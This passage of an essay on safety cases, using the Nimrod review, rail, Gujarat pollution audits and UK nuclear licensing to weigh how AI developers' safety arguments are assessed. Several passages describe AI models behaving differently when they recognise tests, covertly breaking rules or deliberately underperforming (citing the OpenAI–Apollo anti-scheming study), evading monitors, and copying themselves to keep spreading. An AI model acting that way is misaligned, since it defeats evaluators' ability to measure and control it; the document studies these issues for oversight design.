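Haddon-Cave blames the assumption, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. He also describes years of cuts and reorganisation. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's support organisation had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the review on these pressures, notes that managers were not tracking trends in leaks or analysing past failures of the air pipes. An organisation in that state might have botched any kind of safety review, so we can't conclude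 from the Nimrod alone that the safety case format was at fault.

It also can't show how developers behave in front of a demanding assessor. This was military aviation, with no outside regulator of the offshore kind. The ministry owned the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and approved it, and it needed the fleet for operations. In the terms of the payoff model, presentation work had about the same chance of acceptance as real safety work and cost less. (Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority.)

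He found the same habits in other military safety cases. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of "paper safety" and listed a dozen faults, including several about length. Consultants wrote long reports to justify their invoices and to achieve a "thud factor", and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Some had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

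He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a chart that breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and links each to evidence. He had seen charts that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose warnings the Military Aviation Authority summarises, gives an example of how a chart can mislead. In one box, the team claims to have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refers the reader to the hazard log, which is much less tidy. Such a chart could have made the Nimrod's safety case look complete.

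Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to stop their writers from assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) came out two years after the Nimrod review. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her main objection as one about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The argument needs five premises to reach the conclusion that safety cases can do harm:

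1. People writing a safety case start from the presumption that the system is safe enough.
2. People with a conclusion to support seek evidence for it and tend to ignore evidence against it.
3. The evidence they collect is therefore more favourable than an open search would have produced.
4. An assessor who sees mainly this evidence can't fully correct for what is missing.
5. People who trust the case then take less care than they would have taken without it.

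The first two premises come from that summary, and the other three fill in the steps between bias and harm. The third can hold even if nobody hides or invents anything. Suppose an analysis wrongly clears a dangerous system 10 per cent of the time. The team accepts a good result at once, but suspects a mistake when the result is bad and reruns the analysis, for up to three runs in total. If the errors are independent, the chance of clearing the dangerous system rises from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³).

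Engineers in the field take this objection seriously. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. Nimrod also supports the fifth premise, since Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the assessor. An assessor who runs their own tests or talks to maintenance crews sees evidence that the safety case's writer did not choose. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a related criticism, that safety cases rely on the surrounding regulatory culture for their value.

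In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, of the University of York, separate good objections to safety cases from bad ones. They consider confirmation bias a credible risk, but they reject any criticism that assumes engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. That criticism is a version of another of Leveson's complaints. "Only ever" is certainly too strong, but some safety cases are written late. The Nimrod's came three decades after the aircraft. Kelly describes "apologetic" safety cases, which a team writes when the design is already final and a thorough analysis might force an expensive redesign. The team gathers whatever evidence is available and explains why each shortcoming is acceptable.

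Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because governments tend to impose them on industries that are already dangerous, as Britain did after Piper Alpha.

Habli and colleagues concede that the evidence in favour of safety cases is also poor. They found little serious research on whether the money spent on a safety case would reduce risk more if it went to something else, such as complying with detailed technical standards. The main review of the subject relied on earlier literature and interviews, and reports from big projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company is likely to pay to put the same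 system through two different safety processes so that researchers can compare them. Habli and colleagues work on safety cases, so they had little reason to understate the evidence.

Many practitioners speak well of safety cases when researchers ask them, but this can't settle the dispute because both sides would expect it. An engineer who has learned a lot about a system from writing its safety case will approve of the exercise, and so will one who has spent a year collecting favourable evidence and now feels confident. Habli and colleagues suggest that, in the very worst case, producing safety cases does nothing except persuade engineers that safety cases are valuable. The surveys in which offshore companies and inspectors approved of safety cases have the same weakness.

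One proposal is to test rival accounts of how a safety case affects the people who write it. Supporters predict that engineers will find hazards while writing and change the design. Critics predict that engineers will find few hazards this way but become more confident anyway. Researchers could test these predictions by watching a team at work.

Several methods counter Leveson's first premise by having someone look for reasons why the argument fails. Researchers have extended the charts to record objections beside the claims they challenge, and have written procedures for spotting known fallacies. OpenAI's written dissent is another such method. Kelly and John McDermid, his colleague at York, preferred to change the top claim. A team would argue that it has the risks under control and mark where it does not, so that the case can properly include open hazards.

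Haddon-Cave's "risk case" has had less success. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. Some AI researchers have since proposed that assessors read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, though Haddon-Cave meant it as a replacement.

Any of these methods can become a formality. A critic who gets two days at the end of a project and no access to the raw results will raise only mild objections, and the team will answer them all. Kelly warns that organisations usually recognise the skill of building a safety case but overlook the separate skill of criticising one. A developer could train or hire critics, but it has reason to pay for good ones only if the assessor would refuse to accept a safety case that had been weakly criticised.

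### Safety cases that rest on tests of a finished model

Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases for frontier AI could also become "paper safety". They reviewed the sketches and templates that AI researchers have published. Most are arguments that a finished model is safe to deploy because the developer has tested it and can't find a problem. An aircraft engine, they write, is instead safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Testing the engine, for instance against bird strikes, is one step among many.

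A developer that followed the engineers' example would begin its safety case before training the model. It might change its training methods to limit how much the model can help someone build a biological weapon. Its managers might also ask whether to build a new design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read. If the developer starts the case after the model is finished, it is too late for either decision, and the people writing the case have to defend the model as it is.

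The paper also finds gaps in the sketches' arguments. In one sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough, so an assessor can't tell which missing result would have undermined the claim. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the safety case into parts, such as a separate case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

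Some AI researchers distrust safety cases for similar reasons. Greenblatt, for example, thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that the AI literature isn't meant to rubber-stamp models and praise the rigour of its tests.

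Their criticism concerns published sketches, most of them theoretical, so it can't show that developers have used safety cases to mislead anyone. It also doesn't show that starting a safety case earlier would lead to a safer model. The comparison with engines probably sets too high a standard for AI developers, who often can't predict which training decision will make a model deceptive. Until they can, tests of the finished model will have to support more of the safety argument than tests of an engine do.

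Test results can be misleading when models can recognise tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the developer measures a rate of 5 per cent. If further training leads it to recognise 95 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent. The developer can then report a tenfold improvement, although the model behaves as before in real use.

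In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before it acted. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a varied set of tests. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the fall.

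Those figures describe a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and newer models may do better or worse. A developer that reported only the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent in its safety case would mislead the assessor, even though the figures are accurate. The assessor would also need to know how often the model recognised the tests and how it behaved when it did not.

### Documents written for the law

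Developers also write safety documents for legislators and regulators. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must report the results of assessments under that framework and mention any outside evaluators who took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that companies can include this information in the reports they already publish with new models. Because California can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, the developer has a reason to promise less in the framework than in a voluntary policy.

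According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as hacking, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. Like the company's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it sorts models by capability and matches protections to the risk. Anthropic released the framework in December 2025 and wrote that much of it had evolved from practices the company had followed for years. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document for what it considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

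thezvi reads the arrangement less kindly. He wrote in late 2026 that Anthropic had shown it would make "one submission for the law and a different submission ‘for real,’ if necessary". He was discussing Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk reports, and his concern was who would audit them and decide what they must contain.

His charge names only Anthropic, but OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its top tier for hacking describes much the same abilities as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy. The governance framework covers more in some ways. It includes the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, while the 2025 Preparedness Framework covered thousands of deaths or grave injuries,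 or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also has a category for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

The document for the law is weaker on the development of models. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to models in internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is that they might get round human oversight. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it has no counterpart to the Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development. That rule led the company to tighten security around Astra before release. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the document also depends on the computing-power thresholds in the laws.

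OpenAI says that its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go further. Anthropic gives nearly the same reason. It is plausible, because companies would probably write more cautious policies if every internal policy became legally enforceable. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also argued that the law should make developers disclose more detail about their tests and protections. A company planning to satisfy the law with empty documents would have little reason to ask for that, though the extra disclosure would burden Anthropic less than a rival that publishes little.

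SB 53 does not cover promises that a company makes only in its voluntary policy. In December 2025 Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon transparency practices as models improved or competition intensified. In February 2026 it loosened the pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nothing in SB 53 prevented this change, though Anthropic made it publicly rather than quietly.

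A reader of OpenAI's legal framework can't work out in advance which models would pass. The company uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. It does commit to documenting why it accepts each model's risks and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. An assessor can use this list of conditions to check later whether any of them has occurred.

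Having two documents is therefore not proof of gaming, but the assessor is misled if it judges the developer by one while managers base their decisions on the other, or on neither. The Nimrod's safety case described a pipe as in use only during engine start, but crews who had never heard of the document used the pipe throughout their flights.

### How an assessor could tell the difference

An assessor who wants to know whether a safety case reflects real safety work can start by asking what changed because of it. For example, the developer might have altered a training run, rejected a design or delayed a release. If the developer announced the release before its engineers finished the analysis, the analysis probably had little influence on the decision to release.

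The history of the hazard list is harder to tidy up afterwards. A hazard should move from open to acceptable only for a reason such as a repair or a new measurement, but H73 was just relabelled. An assessor could ask an AI developer for the same history and compare it with the record of changes to the model and its safeguards. If the team had closed many hazards but made few changes, that would suggest it had spent its time on wording.

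Assessors can also check a developer's forecasts against what happens. If a developer claims that its model will get round a safeguard less than once in a million tasks, the assessor can compare that claim with monitoring logs a month later. Anyone with the Nimrod's leak records could have checked its safety case in the same way. Even a developer doing real safety work will sometimes be wrong, and it should then revise the estimate and explain what it had misunderstood. If a developer's estimates never change, whatever the logs show, it is probably not using the estimates.

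The assessor can also look for findings that embarrass the developer. OpenAI and Apollo Research weakened their own headline result by publishing their findings on test recognition. Despite his doubts about gaming, thezvi thinks that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often reveal things that embarrass the companies and alarm everyone else. A developer could learn to include a few harmless confessions, so an admission is stronger evidence when it has consequences for the developer, such as a delay or a restriction on who may use the model.

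An assessor could ask a few engineers who work on the model every day to name the model's three worst hazards and say what would make them stop a run. If their answers don't match the safety case, it is not guiding their work. Where a company keeps one framework for the law and another for itself, the assessor could pick a recent decision to delay or restrict a model and ask which framework the managers used.

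An assessor can do all this without reading everything. BAE had left 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards open, so an assessor who checked the work on ten chosen at random would have had only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of missing every open one. Choosing at random also stops the developer from steering the assessor to its best results. But a sample reveals careless work far more reliably than it finds one fatal hazard. Ten random picks from a list of a hundred would have had only a one in ten chance of including H73, so the assessor would still have to read the work on the most catastrophic hazards in full.

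## Who accepts the case and how much proof they demand: rail and nuclear

It matters a great deal who assesses a safety case. British railways changed the assessor twice in twelve years, from a private company to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and then to the rail regulator, so their record offers some evidence of the assessor's effect. Nuclear operators in Britain have long answered to a specialist government regulator, but they must produce an unusual amount of proof, and people now disagree sharply about whether it is worth the cost.

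### When a company accepted its customers' safety cases

In the mid-1990s the British government broke up the state railway and sold it. Railtrack, a private company, took over the tracks and signals and charged separate train companies to use them. Under regulations made in 1994, HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted the safety cases of the train operators that paid it.

The arrangement made some sense, because Railtrack's engineers knew the routes and a crash on its tracks would cost the company dearly. But the legal test was narrow. Railtrack had to satisfy itself only that an operator's procedures would let Railtrack meet its own safety duties. It did not have to judge whether the operator was safe in other respects. The Railway Inspectorate, part of HSE, also saw the operators' cases, but only to check that Railtrack had considered them properly.

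Railtrack earned money when trains ran, which gave it a reason not to delay them. It also owned some of the hazards, so a strict review of an operator's safety case might have shown that drivers needed a better signal, which Railtrack would have had to pay for.

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another train. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to Turner's *Ladbroke Grove 25 years was era defining event* (2024). Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The Thames Trains driver had qualified only about two weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led the inquiry into this crash. He criticised Railtrack for failing to deal with the signal and Thames Trains for its training. The law required both companies to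 work under accepted safety cases.

The crash doesn't show that a government assessor with no commercial interest would have done better, because the Inspectorate also knew about the signal. Cullen heard that it had been short of staff, had not pursued problems vigorously enough, and had trusted the companies too much.

### Why the power moved to HSE

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* came into force on 31 December 2000, months before either part of Cullen's report, and gave HSE the power to accept operators' cases. The track owner could still recommend acceptance or refusal, and HSE had to take the recommendation into account and give reasons if it decided otherwise. This let HSE draw on the track owner's engineers, who knew the routes, though the track owner no longer made the decision.

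Cullen objected more to the conflict of interest in Railtrack's role than to any case it had wrongly accepted. A company that sells access to the track has to weigh its income against its duty to be strict with its customers. Even if its staff ignore the income, passengers and rival companies have reason to doubt it. His second report, in September 2001, proposed wider changes along the same lines, and the government accepted all 74 recommendations at once, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. A separate body for safety standards followed in 2003 and an independent accident investigator in 2005.

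Accident figures can't show whether HSE was a stricter assessor than Railtrack, because by the end of 2003 the industry had also fitted equipment that automatically brakes a train when it passes a red signal. A separate regulation required this equipment. As with the shutdown valves offshore, a direct order came alongside the safety cases, so the effect of the safety cases themselves is hard to see.

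### Why certificates replaced the cases

In 2006 the government dropped railway safety cases. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives two reasons. A European directive required member states to use safety certificates, so that train companies could work across borders under similar rules. Officials also wanted less bureaucracy. They hoped to cut the number of companies that needed formal permission by perhaps a quarter, and to move inspectors from reading safety cases to checking how operators controlled risks "on the ground".

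Mainline train operators still needed a regulator's acceptance before they could run, so the burden of proof stayed with them. The Office of Rail Regulation (ORR, now the Office of Rail and Road) took over from HSE as the assessor in April 2006. Each operator had to get ORR to accept its safety management system, meaning its arrangements for finding and controlling risks, and its provisions for the network it used.

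| | Safety cases before the change | Certificates from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How long acceptance lasted | Indefinitely, with a review after three years | Five years at most |
| What an operator did before a major change | Agreed the revision with HSE | Notified ORR |
| Whether the regulator could withdraw acceptance | The regulations had no provision for it | Yes |

Certificates therefore shifted some of the regulator's control from before a change to after it. Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, was unhappy for a different reason. The old rules had made train operators comply with its safety case, whereas the directive treated everyone on the railway as equals who had to cooperate.

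Officials expected the switch to inspection to improve safety but couldn't estimate by how much. They put the cost of mainline accidents at £154 million a year, leaving out injuries to passengers. A later review, the Department for Transport and ORR's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems*, repeats the original estimate that the 2006 regulations would cost businesses between £5.0 million and £9.4 million a year. On these figures the regulations would have had to prevent roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the accident costs to pay for themselves. (The comparison is rough, since the regulations also covered trams, metros and heritage lines.)

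ORR hired a consultancy to follow the results for three years. The last round of surveys in GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010) had only 23 respondents. Of the 11 who compared costs, six said a certificate cost less than a safety case. Eight of 12 said certification had not changed safety. There was less evidence of the promised move towards inspection. Eleven of 18 said inspectors' visits lasted as long as they had under safety cases, although three of 15 reported visits of six to eight hours, a larger share than at the start.

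People in the rail industry apparently gave up some paperwork without noticing any loss of safety. This supports critics who think much of a safety case is dispensable, but only mildly, because people in the industry might not notice a small rise in the risk of a rare crash. By 2021 the government was willing to keep the regulations on the basis of 32 survey responses.

Outside the main line, the 2006 rules replaced the Inspectorate's approval of new equipment with checks by a "competent person", who could be an employee. Tram operators worried that they could not rely on the builders of a new line to check it, because the builders would be under commercial pressure to hand it over with problems unresolved. Heritage railways wanted to keep the Inspectorate's approval, which most of them got for free. Officials replied that regulators should directly approve equipment only where the risks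 are highest, and that whoever introduces new equipment is best placed to control its risks, but they gave both sectors longer to adjust.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Researchers in India tried different assessors at the same time on similar companies, which the railway never did. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

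About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. False readings clustered just under the legal limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, so the difference can't simply come from honest firms joining the reformed one.

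The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest amount, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Neither the pollution limit nor the burden of proof had changed. The factories spent money on cleaner operation because a flattering report had become harder to buy. In the payoff model, this corresponds to a wider gap between the chance of acceptance for real safety work and the chance for presentation work.

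We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. More inspection alone seems to have less effect. In a companion experiment, the same regulator doubled how often it inspected some factories, and those factories complied only slightly more often.

Smoke is also easier to audit than an AI model. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit. An AI assessor could re-run a test of hacking ability in much the same way, but would find it harder to re-check a judgement that a model has no hidden intention to deceive.

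### How Britain licenses nuclear power

A company that wants to build or operate a nuclear power station in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Each licence carries 36 standard conditions. One requires the company to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Another requires periodic reviews, normally every ten years, in which the operator compares an ageing plant with modern standards and looks for improvements worth making. Other conditions cover changes to the plant and the limits within which staff may run it. ONR can also set hold points, such as the first loading of nuclear fuel, which the operator needs ONR's consent to pass.

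ONR doesn't read everything. Its specialists take a sample, weighted towards the most serious hazards, and leave the operator responsible for the whole argument.

Designers can seek an opinion much earlier through generic design assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has committed to building it on a particular site. This usually takes four years or more, and the designer pays for the regulators' time. In 2009, while examining the EPR, a French reactor, ONR worried that the computers that controlled the plant were too closely linked to the computers that would shut it down in an emergency, so one fault might disable both. The designers added a backup safety system that doesn't use computers. If they had written the safety case after construction, they would probably have had to defend the original arrangement.

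ONR publishes numerical targets for its assessors. The chance of an accident at a plant killing 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 per year, and ideally below one in ten million. If the plant meets the stricter figure, assessors need not press for further improvements, but the operator is still legally required to look for them. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case uses the same stricter figure, but for an event ten times as deadly.

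Nuclear engineers can argue for such small numbers because they know how often parts fail. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. If one in every hundred failures of the first pump comes from something that also stops the second, such as a flood, they fail together about ten times as often. The argument therefore depends heavily on independence, which is why ONR cared about the EPR's computers. AI developers have far less data on how often their safeguards fail. Their safeguards also tend to share weaknesses, since a prompt that fools a model may also fool a monitor built from a similar model.

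The reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland show how demanding the system can be. In March 2018 their operator, EDF, shut one down for inspection and found more cracks in its graphite core than it had expected. An earthquake might shift the cracked bricks and stop the control rods from entering the core. The reactor stayed off for more than two years while EDF gathered evidence, including from tests in which University of Bristol researchers shook a scale model of a core on an earthquake table. In August 2020 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allowed the reactor to restart, but only for about six months of operation. EDF closed the station for good in January 2022.

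This is close to what supporters of a reversed burden of proof hope to see from AI developers. Each month without permission cost EDF a month of electricity sales, the assessor understood the subject, and EDF paid for research into the hazard that might have killed people. That hazard was single and well defined, and its physics was known.

### How much safety is enough: the ALARP sum

British law requires nuclear operators, railways and offshore companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A 1949 court case about a coal mine set the rough test, which is that a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. No court has said how large the disproportion must be, so engineers often use a multiplier called the disproportion factor.

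Suppose a measure costs £5 million and would save 0.4 lives, on average, over the life of a plant. The operator values each life saved at £2 million, so the benefit is £0.8 million. These figures are illustrative. The measure is required whenever

cost ≤ disproportion factor × expected lives saved × value of a life.

With a factor of 10, the right-hand side is £8 million, and the operator has to pay for the measure. With a factor of 3, it is £2.4 million, and the operator may refuse. The threshold is a factor of 6.25. HSE has not fixed a factor, but its guidance cites the factors used at the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor: 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for workers, and 10 for high risks to the public.

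Two honest assessors could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about this measure. A regulator can make the operator spend more by raising the factor. But the operator usually calculates how many lives the measure would save, so it can also influence the result.

For rare catastrophes, that estimate matters much more than the factor. An AI safeguard that lowers the chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths by one in 2,500 also saves 0.4 expected lives, but nobody can estimate such a chance precisely. If the true reduction is ten times smaller, the benefit falls to £80,000, and even a factor of 10 doesn't justify the spending. If it is ten times larger, the benefit is £8 million, and the developer should pay even without a multiplier. If lawmakers copied ALARP into an AI statute, whoever chose the probability would largely decide how much developers had to spend.

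Before the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Thames Trains had considered a system that would have stopped its trains from passing red signals. It commissioned a cost-benefit analysis, which found that the safety benefit didn't justify the cost. The analysis may have been reasonable given the information available, since a sound decision can still turn out badly. But it also allowed the company to cite a calculation as its reason for leaving the hazard in place.

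Even experienced duty holders don't always weigh costs and benefits properly. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* explains that ORR, the rail regulator, began a review in 2024 of whether railway companies systematically test what is reasonably practicable. ORR published ten recommendations in March 2025. A year later, it wrote that the review had found room for more consistency, and that the industry had since updated its guidance and introduced an online course. The general duty behind these calculations dates from 1974, whereas AI developers would start with much less to build on.

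### What the proof has cost

Critics of British nuclear regulation most often cite Hinkley Point C, which EDF is building in Somerset. In 2016 EDF expected it to cost £18 billion, in 2015 prices. By January 2024 the estimate was between £31 billion and £35 billion. EDF said then that adapting the French design to British rules had required 7,000 changes, 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete.

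EDF gave those figures while explaining an overrun, so it had reason to emphasise other people's demands. The count also mixes trivial changes with important ones, and some of the steel and concrete may have been worth buying. Still, a developer with a design approved in one country can't assume that its evidence will satisfy an assessor in another.

The UK Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), appointed by the government and led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It blamed a complicated system of overlapping regulators in which people paid more attention to process than to safe outcomes. It criticised the caution of both the industry and the regulators. Its 47 recommendations included a single lead body for nuclear decisions and clearer rules on when a risk is small enough that operators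 can stop reducing it.

Engineers lose nothing by proposing an unnecessary analysis, but if they leave it out, they may have to explain the omission to a regulator or a public inquiry. Regulators face the same pressure, because the public will remember an accident at a plant they approved but will never hear about a safe plant that nobody built. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval, too, an assessor that doesn't pay for research keeps asking for more of it.

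The government accepted the recommendations in principle and promised a plan to carry them out. Conservation groups, including the Wildlife Trusts, objected strongly to proposals to loosen habitat protections and disputed the taskforce's account of what it costs to protect fish at Hinkley. Much of this argument is about wildlife and planning, which affect the price of a power station but have little to do with reactor safety cases.

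It is also unclear how much of the cost comes from safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled in American plants between 1976 and 2017. Safety regulations explained only part of the increase, and falling productivity on building sites was another major cause. In Britain, Hitachi won approval for its reactor design in 2017 but suspended its planned power station in Wales in 2019 because it couldn't agree on financing with the government, a problem that looser rules on proof would not have solved by themselves.

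### Whether the extra spending bought safety

Britain hasn't had a major reactor accident since the Windscale fire in 1957. Its regulators might deserve much of the credit, but we can't tell from the record whether the last billion pounds spent on proving safety made any difference. Suppose ten reactors each have a one in 100,000 chance of a severe accident per year. The country should expect one accident every 10,000 years, or one every 100,000 years if much stricter rules make each reactor ten times safer. Seventy years without an accident is consistent with either rate.

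France and South Korea have built many reactors at lower cost and haven't had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima either. This suggests that Britain could get similar safety for less money, but the evidence is weak because such accidents are so rare. Individual decisions provide better evidence. The EPR's extra shutdown system removed a recognisable way for the plant to fail, and the research on Hunterston's graphite reduced uncertainty about a known defect. A fifth review of a calculation that nobody doubts does neither, but its cost would still be counted as safety spending along with the other two.

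Strict proof requirements can reduce safety outside the plant. If they make nuclear power so expensive that a country burns more coal instead, more people die from air pollution, and the reactor's safety case doesn't include those deaths. A default-halt rule for AI could similarly delay a model that would help researchers find medicines or repair insecure software. These losses count against a strict standard unless it prevents greater harm.

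The potential harm from frontier AI may well be large enough to justify a higher safety objective than nuclear power's. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but an AI system could copy itself onto other computers and keep spreading after its operators notice. Supporters of a default halt can therefore accept much of the taskforce's criticism of nuclear regulation and still want a higher objective for AI, as long as they don't treat the amount of paperwork as a measure of safety.

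### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host in the autumn of 2026, such as METR and Apollo Research, can see much more than an assessor who receives a finished document. Because they sit with the engineers, they can hear about a test that went badly or notice that a team has stopped looking for a problem. In Milgrom's terms, they are more likely to know that a developer is holding something back. That would be an improvement on the Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed off reports without reading them.

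The access has limits, though. For example, Anthropic does not share its model architectures with METR. thezvi thinks the evaluators got less access than the companies promised, and attributes this to trade secrets and the cost and nuisance of hosting outsiders. A company could therefore give less access than it promised without having anything shameful to hide.

The evaluators also have no power to decide, since their findings are meant to inform the developer's own safety case. After 2000, Railtrack could likewise advise on operators' cases but not accept them, but its advice went to HSE, which had the power to refuse. An embedded evaluator whose warning goes only to the company must rely on the company to listen, or on being allowed to publish. Thezvi makes a related complaint about outside testing in general. He writes that the major developers already do it, but that the tests don't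 constrain them if nothing follows from a bad result.

Until at least 2025, METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free access and computing credits. It is less clear who pays the other evaluators. Even an evaluator that charges nothing depends on the developer for access, which it needs to do its research, attract staff and stay relevant. If it embarrasses the developer, it may not get access again. The Gujarat auditors similarly depended on the companies they audited for the next year's contract.

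A law could borrow most of the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay a levy into a central fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and a public body would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers could refuse an evaluator only for a genuine conflict of interest. A second team would repeat a random share of the tests on a saved copy of the model. If the first team had reported 10 results as safer than they were, and the second team rechecked each result with a probability of 20 per cent, the second team would have an 89 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of those 10 (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

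Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy, because Gujarat had plenty of auditing firms and only a few organisations can competently look for deception in a frontier model. Many of their staff know the developers' staff, and some will want to work for a developer later. Evaluators also need months to learn how a company's systems work, so rotating them often would waste much of what they learn. A government might do better to keep a team in place for a year or two and guarantee the team's funding whatever it reports.

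Public funding doesn't guarantee that an assessor is competent. A frontier developer can outbid a government for almost any engineer, and an assessor with a small staff will rely on the developer's explanations. The rail Inspectorate had no commercial stake in Ladbroke Grove, but it still trusted the companies too much. Developers would have little reason to do real safety work if their assessor was independent but couldn't follow the argument, or could follow it but had a conflict of interest. The railway's arrangement after 2000, in which experts advised and a regulator decided, looks more promising.

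### When nobody can meet the standard

An honest, expert and well-funded assessor may still demand proof that nobody can supply. In the payoff model, a developer that faces an almost impossible standard gains nothing from better safety work and looks for a way round the rule. Nuclear operators rarely face this problem, because reactors have passed before and engineers know broadly what would satisfy ONR. No safety case for a highly capable AI model has passed yet. A developer could double its alignment budget and make its model much safer, and the assessor might still have to refuse approval.

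Some people would accept this result. They would say that no one should run a model unless someone can show it is safe enough, and that it isn't the regulator's job to keep developers motivated. For a sufficiently dangerous model, they may be right. But a government that takes this view can't also count on the rule to draw private money into safety research. It would probably have to fund much of the research itself, at universities or in its own laboratories.

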